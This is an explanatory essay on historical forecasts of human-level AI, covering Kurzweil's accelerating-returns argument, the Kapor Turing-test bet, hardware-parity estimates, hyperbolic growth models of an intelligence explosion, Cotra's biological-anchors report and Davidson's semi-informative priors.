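Ray Kurzweil thought Moravec and Bostrom were too cautious about the growth of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 ops by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He then plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

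Kurzweil's explanation was that people use each generation of technology to build the next. In the simplest version of his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. He then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially and produces a "double exponential" curve. (The formula he printed as the solution has only the square of the time in its exponent, which grows more slowly, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.) The curve he fitted to the 49 machines implies a doubling time of about eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2050.

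From this curve Kurzweil calculated that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, but he thought another technology would take over, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits had replaced single transistors. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, and its successor continues the trend. By 2001 there had been five such technologies, so it is reasonable to expect a sixth, but the model does not guarantee that engineers will find one in time.

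The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a broader doubt in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might build superintelligent machines within a century but considered this less likely than Kurzweil's readers supposed. He pointed out that progress in fields such as transport and energy seemed to have slowed. Kurzweil's data don't address this objection, because they show acceleration only in computing.

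Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and he repeated both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares only its title with Amodei's essay, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will do everything that any human being can do. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. This is a later event than Vinge's Singularity. Kurzweil thinks a machine that reaches human level will soon go far beyond it, so his equivalent of Vinge's event would come shortly after 2029. The often-repeated 2045 therefore makes the two men's forecasts look further apart than they were.

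### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner chooses.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules the two men had agreed on. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by typed message for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The judges then say which candidates they believe are human and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

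These rules are much stricter than those of the test in which GPT-4.5 beat Turing's threshold. A committee that includes a representative of each side chooses the judges, who have two hours with each candidate instead of five minutes. Kurzweil has also declined to claim an easy win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot Eugene Goostman unconvincing, published a transcript of his conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims before any real success.

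Neither man had won by October 2025, when forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. If he wins, he will have been right about conversation, the ability that language models learn best. But a machine could pass the test by typing and still be unable to cook a meal or run a laboratory, so he could win the bet even if no one has built an AI that does "everything that any human being can do".

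### The hardware arrived roughly on time

Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops by October 2005, so supercomputers had passed Moravec's estimate within the predicted period. The later dates in the table come from the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a standard set of equations. This measure counts high-precision arithmetic operations, which do not correspond exactly to the operations in any of the brain estimates.

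| Forecast | Brain estimate (ops) | Machine | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Fastest supercomputer | 2010 | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2.5 × 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Fugaku, 2020 |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | Before 2019 | Summit, 2018 |
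| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Costing about $1,000 | 2020s | Graphics cards, early 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Costing $1,000 | About 2023 | Roughly a hundred times too slow in 2023 |

Bostrom's forecasts of computer speed were accurate. Between December 1997 and June 2018, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every fifteen months, in the middle of the range he had used. The forecast he made in 2000 came true months early. This was partly luck, because Blue Gene/L was about four times slower than IBM had planned and later machines made up the difference.

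Moravec's date for cheap machines also held up, if the simple, low-precision arithmetic of a graphics card counts. Kurzweil's date did not, because a card costing about $1,000 in 2023 performed on the order of 10^14 operations a second, not the 2 × 10^16 his forecast required. The price of computing had fallen more slowly than his double exponential implied, and ordinary exponential growth described the period better.

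The estimates of the brain's computing power have also held up fairly well. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed several ways of making them in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Most of the methods gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures fall inside the main range, and Bostrom's unrounded figure is just above it. But the range still spans a factor of 10,000, and four decades of work since Moravec began have not narrowed it much.

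Supercomputers passed the lowest of these estimates 21 years ago and the highest six years ago, but no machine can yet do the full range of human intellectual work. This doesn't refute Moravec, who expected supercomputers to be busy with other things and allowed until mid-century, or Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that software would probably take many false starts, so that machine intelligence would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. It does show that the date of hardware parity alone is a poor guide to the date of human-level AI. The time needed for software was the largest part of the total, and all of these forecasters had to guess it.

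### The software objection

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In an Edge interview, *The Singularity*, he said most observers accepted that the hardware would exist within about twenty years and that the software was more controversial. He planned to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, lists his reasons for thinking this possible by the end of the 2020s. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data collected by neuroscientists were both doubling every year, and he expected working models of the brain to follow soon after the data.

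In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch, and none of these was likely by 2045.

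They doubted that people would understand the brain in time because of what they called the "complexity brake". The economist Arnold Kling quotes their explanation of it in *The Complexity Brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. If that is right, doubling the data will not double anyone's understanding.

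They thought duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a map of the brain's structure does not show how it works. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight, which requires knowing how the bird's parts act together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. As for building intelligence from scratch, they thought AI programs had remained brittle, performing well on the task they were designed for but failing on slightly different ones.

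Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. His main reply was that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves claimed, because the instructions for building it have to fit into the genome. He put these at about 25 million bytes after compression. Moravec had similarly argued in 1998 that because people have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genetic information, most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns that learning later adjusts.

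Kurzweil's reply limits how much information the initial design contains, but not how hard the design is to discover. Working out even a short program from its behaviour can take a very long time, and the genome describes how to grow a brain without spelling out the principles by which the finished brain thinks. Still, if the design is compact and learning supplies the rest, engineers might find some other compact design that also learns. Allen and Greaves gave no strong reason to rule this out.

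Vinge (2005) also took the software problem seriously. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, he imagined a future in which hardware and software had reached an equilibrium and programmers could choose only between "software archeology and re-inventing the wheel". But his half-serious law, which ties software to the logarithm of hardware, is less discouraging than it sounds, because the logarithm of something that grows exponentially rises by the same amount every year. Software would therefore improve at a steady rate until hardware stopped doubling.

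### What learning machines have shown since

Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience so far. Researchers didn't complete a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024, and nobody is close to copying a human brain. Kurzweil's method for producing the software will almost certainly not be ready by 2029.

Most of these forecasters had undervalued the approach that eventually produced the software. In 1998 Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, would work for more than a few thousand neurons, because training took far longer as networks grew. He guessed that neuroscience would supply the principles of learning by 2012. In that year Hinton and two of his students used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 artificial neurons on two gaming graphics cards, and it recognised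 objects in photographs far better than any rival. Bostrom's date was about right, but the advance came from faster computers, which made an old method work on large networks, rather than from neuroscience.

This was good evidence for the hardware view, and OpenAI's GPT-3 added to it in 2020. GPT-3 had essentially the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many adjustable connections, and it could do many new tasks after seeing only a few examples. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that for seventy years researchers had kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and general methods that could use more computing had kept overtaking those programs. Moravec predicted in 1998 that large computers "at the factory" would learn from huge collections of examples, and that people would then copy the results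 onto many smaller machines. Language models work in much this way. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that computers would learn by reading the world's books and journals, although he expected this a few years too early.

Hardware was only part of the explanation. The transformer, invented in 2017, made much better use of the same chips, and researchers have since found many other ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing. By 2024 companies were training models on clusters of 100,000 chips, each performing about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. The total of 10^20 is a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range, and by most estimates is enough to match the brain's computing power. Present systems still lack some abilities that people have, which suggests that raw speed was not the only thing missing.

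One problem with forecasts based on hardware parity is that they leave out the computing needed for training. Moravec and Bostrom estimated the speed needed to run a mind in real time, but a modern network uses most of its computing earlier, while it learns. A company might be able to run a human-level program on one machine but need thousands of machines for months to train it. Cotra's 2020 forecast therefore started from the total computing needed for training instead of the speed of the brain.

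## Growth curves that reach infinity at a finite date

Forecasts based on hardware parity assume that people keep improving computers at a human pace. Some writers asked what would happen if computers took over the research, so that each improvement made the next one come sooner. This is a quantitative version of Good's argument. Under some assumptions, computing power becomes infinite within a few years, which doesn't happen even with Kurzweil's double exponential growth.

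### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate stays constant. Savings that earn 5% a year double about every fourteen years, and the total is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. One equation covers both cases:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here y is the quantity (computing power, population or economic output), and its growth rate is a·y^b. If b is 0, the rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is greater than 0, every increase in y raises the rate. Starting from y₀ at time 0, the solution is

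y(t) = (y₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / (a·b·y₀^b)

At t*, y is infinite, and the equation gives no value for any later time. The growth rate at the start is a·y₀^b, so t* = 1/(b × starting growth rate). If b = 1 and the starting rate is 5% a year, y reaches infinity in twenty years.

| Years | Exponential growth at 5% | Hyperbolic growth starting at 5% |
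|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |

After five years the two curves differ by only 4%, which errors in the data could easily hide. With b = 1, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity.

### Yudkowsky's halving years

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, published an essay online called *Staring into the Singularity*. He later co-founded the Singularity Institute. He announced the essay on the Extropians mailing list, which was for enthusiasts of radical technology (Yudkowsky, 1996). *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's opening argument:

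1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. It does so because researchers put in two years of work.
3. If the researchers are AI programs running on the computers they improve, then after the first doubling they do two years of work in one calendar year.
4. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years in total. After twenty doublings, the machines are about a million times faster, two minutes remain, and the next doubling takes one minute. If the programs moved to faster hardware continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, the general equation would apply with b = 1, and their speed would become infinite after 2.9 years.

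The essay adds that, given an estimate of the brain's processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021". Ten days after announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, listed his inputs in an email. He put the brain at 10^17 ops and computers at 10^12, with speed doubling every 18 months. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, which puts hardware parity in 2021. With 18-month doublings, infinity follows three years after parity, and in the email he put the Singularity at about 2025. Another version of the essay, quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, put human-equivalent computers at around 2035.

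Supercomputers passed 10^17 ops three years ahead of this schedule, but no program could do a hardware engineer's job, so the doublings did not speed up. Lorrey (1996) quotes an exchange in which Hanson objected, within days of the argument's appearance, that computer power is not the same as smartness.

Other members of the list pointed out that engineers already used computers to design faster computers. Finney (1996) thought this feedback explained exponential progress, and Sullivan (1998) saw no reason why the next stage should be explosive. One answer is that the existing loop includes people, whose thinking doesn't get any faster. Yudkowsky later used this point in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers ten years older or newer than their own. He expected the pace of progress to change much less than the speed of the machines. Replacing the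 engineers with programs would remove this limit and could plausibly change the kind of growth as well as the rate, at least while thinking is the slowest part of the work.

When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the sequence only illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation". He still treated it as a minimum, because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. Hanson (1998) answered that it might be greatly optimistic in other ways. Hanson was right that this disqualifies it as a minimum, because every important assumption behind a minimum has to be cautious.

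### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff's 1985 estimate was part of a fuller model, published eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes a series of milestones, with the general theory of intelligence as what he considered the main bottleneck. The next milestones were a machine that could work on improving itself and one that could read almost any English text, followed by Milestone E, a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. At Milestone F, machines would together match the whole community of computer scientists, and at Milestone G they would far exceed it.

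He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, so about 10,000 copies of the Milestone E machine should match them. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its memory could then be copied cheaply. He expected Milestone F to come about ten years after E.

He used two equations for the step from F to G. Let c be the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is annual spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community every year at starting prices.

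dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation describes money buying artificial researchers at the current price, and the second describes a larger community bringing that price down faster. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price every four years, which was the trend he saw in 1985. Together they give

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with b = 1. He calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.62 years if R = 1, after 11.11 years if R = 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R = 0.01. Spending a hundred times more therefore shortens the wait by less than a factor of five.

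Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only 100 million by 2025, after forty years of repeated price halving. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts what he called the "infinity point" around 2036, if somebody had written the software by 2025. In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of the hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, but had probably overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much.

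He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and that the doubtful part here was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. But under his equation, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, then one more year to reach a hundred times its original size. It reaches that size only six weeks before the infinity point, where he had least reason to trust the equation.

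### Two fits to history

Yudkowsky and Solomonoff described a feedback loop that did not yet exist. Others looked for hyperbolic growth in the historical record. The best-known example is *Doomsday* (1960), by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* suggests that a human population's growth rate should rise with its size, because people communicate and a larger population can cooperate better against nature. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

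They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a formula covering two thousand years. The population becomes infinite in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and they chose Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. They wrote that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but would be "squeezed to death". UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni article, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek, but Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) put the date in its headline.

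The formula was fairly accurate at first. It gives 2.8 billion people in 1960 and twice as many in late 1993, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the real population was slightly above the formula's figure in 1994. The formula puts the next doubling, to 11.2 billion, in mid-2010, when the real population was about 7 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before it reaches infinity, it gives about 1.7 trillion, roughly two hundred times the actual number.

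Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a break in the feedback loop between population and technology. More people produced more inventions, which fed more people. But population growth began to slow in the 1960s, and families in richer countries had fewer children even though they could feed more. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers, without anyone having more children. This is essentially Solomonoff's first equation.

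David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of one curve. Output becomes infinite in nearly all of them, and the median date is 2047.

Roodman did not expect infinite output either. He took the result as a sign that economic growth is unstable in the long run, and noted that the model leaves out natural resources. A version that includes their depletion can end in collapse. The model also fits recent history badly, because it needs growth to accelerate, but world output growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. His data do not include AI, so 2047 is not a forecast of when people will build a superhuman machine, although such a machine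 might make growth speed up again.

The same kind of record can also support a curve that never reaches infinity. Hanson fitted economic history with a few exponential phases, each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. Finney noted that extending this pattern gives an economy that doubles every two years sometime in the next few decades, but thought the projection deserved little credence without an explanation of why the phases change. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson used a separate model in which the supply of investment limits growth, and put the change to a fast phase about a century and a half away.

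### Where the equations stop working

No population or computer can be infinite, so any equation that gives an infinite value at some date must fail before then. The date partly reflects how strongly growth speeds up further growth in the model, but we can't use it to work out when the equation fails or what happens then. Von Foerster and his colleagues noticed that their formula also fails for the distant past, where it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

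Energy, materials and heat removal all limit computing. Multiplying the right side of the general equation by (1 − y/K), where K is the largest possible value of y, makes the curve level off at K. While y is far below K, the curve looks almost the same as one with no limit, so a good fit to past growth is little evidence that the limit is far away.

Research may also get harder. In Yudkowsky's sequence, every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes f times as much work as the last, while the researchers still think twice as fast after each one. Each doubling then takes f/2 times as long as the one before, and if f is less than 2, the whole sequence takes 4/(2 − f) years.

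| Work per doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.9 times | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | Infinite after 40 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential, never infinite |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Slower than exponential |

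In the general equation, f = 2 corresponds to b = 0, and a larger f makes b negative. The result therefore depends on whether the difficulty of research grows slower or faster than the speed of the researchers.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 21 doublings, that is about 14% more work for each doubling than for the one before, or f = 1.14. This would delay Yudkowsky's infinity only from 4 years to about 4.7. Difficulty rising at that rate would not prevent an explosion, but nobody knows whether the rate would stay at 14%.

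Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, offers computer chess as evidence of stronger diminishing returns. Computing power and the efficiency of chess programs both grew exponentially for over thirty years, but the programs' Elo ratings rose only linearly. However, every 100 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. This makes the evidence less conclusive, because nobody has established whether Elo ratings or the odds of winning are the better measure of intelligence.

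Some steps don't get faster when the researchers think faster. A factory needs time to make a chip, and an experiment takes as long as the process it measures. In the debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson added that society has always had more ideas than it could put into practice, so the rate at which it absorbs change has long limited growth.

Even a short fixed delay removes the infinity. If making the new hardware adds three months to each of Yudkowsky's doublings, every doubling takes at least three months. Growth then settles into an exponential that multiplies computing power by 16 every year, and machines become a thousand times faster after about six and a half years instead of four.

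## Models that give a probability for each year

Three models published between 2020 and 2023 estimate the chance of arrival by different years, such as 2030, 2043 or 2100, whereas a growth equation gives a single date and no indication of how reliable it is. One model starts from the computing needed to train an AI system, another from the number of years researchers have tried and failed, and the third from a list of events that must all happen before a deadline. Their estimates of the chance of arrival by 2043 range from under 1% to about a third.

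### The computing needed for training

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated the total number of operations needed to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that many, instead of estimating the date of hardware parity. In AXRP's 2021 interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster.

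Her main estimate of the training computation has four steps.

1. A brain performs about 10^15 ops. Cotra expected a machine of similar ability to be less efficient, and allowed it 10^16.
2. In existing networks, the number of parameters (adjustable connections) rises in step with the ops. A network running at 10^16 ops would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
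3. Larger networks need more examples to learn from. She assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.
4. Each example takes a certain amount of experience, which she called the effective horizon. This is roughly how long the network has to act before it can learn whether it did well.

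The total is the ops multiplied by the seconds of experience per example and the number of examples. An error in the ops estimate is almost squared in the total, because a faster network also has more parameters and needs more examples. If the machine needs 10^17 ops instead of 10^16, the total is about 63 times larger.

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A prediction of the next word can be scored immediately, but a business plan may take years to score. Her median for the total ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 operations, depending on the horizon. GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. She therefore kept three versions of this estimate and added three other estimates, also based on biology.

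| Anchor | How Cotra estimated the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 (10^24 operations), times 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network whose examples last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network whose examples last hours or days | 30% |
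| Long horizon | A brain-sized network whose examples last months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first animals with neurons (10^41 operations) | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

She multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000 because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. The evolution figure comes mostly from nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and at 10,000 operations per second each, they perform 10^25 operations per second together, more than all human brains do. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that makes 10^41 operations.

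Cotra treated the evolution figure as close to an upper limit, because researchers had evidently done much better than natural selection. The computation that trained AlphaStar amounts to less than a second of evolution, and on this comparison should have produced only something like a primitive jellyfish. At the low end, she ruled out anything below 10^23 operations and gave less probability to anything below 10^27, because companies could already afford training on that scale and would have built a transformative AI if it were enough.

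### From an amount of computing to a date

Cotra converted these amounts into years by projecting how fast the price of computing would fall, how much more companies would spend on their largest training runs, and how far improved methods would reduce the computing needed for a given result. Multiplying the three gives the growth in "effective compute". The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted estimates for which someone could afford the computing by then. Cotra assumed that nobody would build it this century if even evolution's total would not be enough.

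Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that her best guess was a 10% chance that the training would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, though someone would still have to do it.

In a simplified calculation, the forecast date depends more on how fast effective compute grows than on how much is needed. Suppose that effective compute in 2020 fell short by a factor of 10^12. According to Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which would close the gap in just under 22 years, around 2042. Her own median is later because she expected growth to slow as spending and improvements in method approached their limits. If the requirement is a thousand times larger, the date is only five and a half years later. But if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the original gap closes in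 under 12 years, around 2032.

The figure of 10.7 comes from the research group Epoch AI's estimates of what actually happened. Cotra was nearly right about prices and spending, but she badly underestimated progress in methods, expecting them to become about 1.3 times as efficient every year when they became about 3 times as efficient. Her main evidence was a finding that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than that because progress on one narrow task might exaggerate progress in general. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any of the others.

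In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI systems help with AI research, and the median moved to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into that version in 2025, the median moved to 2030. The date depends mostly on the growth rate, although most of the argument is about the anchors. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date.

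### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's own median moved to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included that she now thought automating AI research might be enough to transform the economy, and that she was more confident that training with short horizons would work. Her figures imply an average of a little over 3 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2036, and almost 4 a year from 2036 to 2040. If nobody has built transformative AI by 2036, the implied chance for the following year is nearly 6%.

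Cotra's latest forecasts are about milestones and give no median year. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI companies could fully automate their research by the end of that year. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that outdoes the leading expert in every field at comparable cost, which is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. Her 2020 model gave only about a 5% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2028.

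A month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She kept the 10% estimate and considered full automation of AI research much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for that year.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

The 2021 essay in which Yudkowsky brought up Platt's law mainly attacked the method. He argued that brains and computers use resources differently, so the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new ways of building AI, whose resource needs would have no fixed relation to those of the neural networks of 2020.

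Commenters on the essay discussed how much of AI's progress comes from hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so a forecaster who has to extrapolate from inputs should give computing the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, asked whether any amount of computing power would let an old-fashioned chatbot compete with GPT-3.

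Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra along with Dario Amodei, offered figures from chess that support both of them. With modern software, the winner of the 1995 computer championship could have played as well on a fiftieth of the computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, the cost would have fallen far more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to matter more. But software matters more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any hardware. Better methods are often the ones that can make use of more computing power, so the contributions of hardware and software can't be cleanly separated.

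Kosoy also suggested using the anchors more modestly, as upper limits. If evolution found the best possible method, machines will match brains when they have as much computing power, and if it did not, they may match them sooner. Karnofsky defended the report along similar lines in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Readers mostly remembered the report's median, but the evidence is better read as setting an upper limit.

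Yudkowsky predicted that when AGI was two years away, someone would still be publishing estimates based on biology that put it thirty years away. In Alexander's paraphrase, quoted in *Bio Anchors*, Cotra's side replied that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. If so, the method doesn't follow Platt's law, because its forecast stays at the same year instead of moving later as time passes.

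As Cotra expected, no new kind of AI has so far replaced large neural networks, and computing has remained a good guide to their progress. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late an estimate. He had argued that existing methods might succeed early, or that researchers might find better ones before then. Forecasters can keep the effective compute calculation without basing it on biology, as the AI Futures Project does by estimating the compute needed from the measured performance of AI systems.

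### A rule based on years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out what a reasonable person should believe about when AGI might be built, deliberately ignoring nearly everything known about how AI works. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He relied on little more than this definition and the fact that researchers have wanted to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not succeeded.

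Treat every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial the forecaster has only a vague idea of that chance, which she can express as if she had already seen one success in N imaginary trials. She therefore gives the first year a chance of 1/N. After n real years without success, she has seen one success in N + n trials, and gives the next year

1 / (N + n)

The chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of a failure in the year after that is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When she multiplies these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

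m / (N + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed since 1956 without AGI, and 16 more years remained until the end of 2036. If N is 2, the formula is the "rule of succession" of the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace. It gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but only because it assumes a 50% chance of AGI in the first year after Dartmouth. Davidson considered this assumption absurd. He compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and settled on about 1 in 300 for the first year.

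| Chance for the first year | AGI by end of 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by end of 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

When the probability for the first year is as low as 1 in 300, the year the count starts hardly affects the forecast. The forecast depends almost entirely on that initial probability, because 64 years of failure are weak evidence against something expected to take centuries.

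Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, however, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years and the computing used to develop AI. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, the 16 years to 2036 contain 3.6 times as much work as the field's entire previous history, though only a quarter as many calendar years. Counting effort therefore raises the estimated chance considerably. Combining the versions gave him a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

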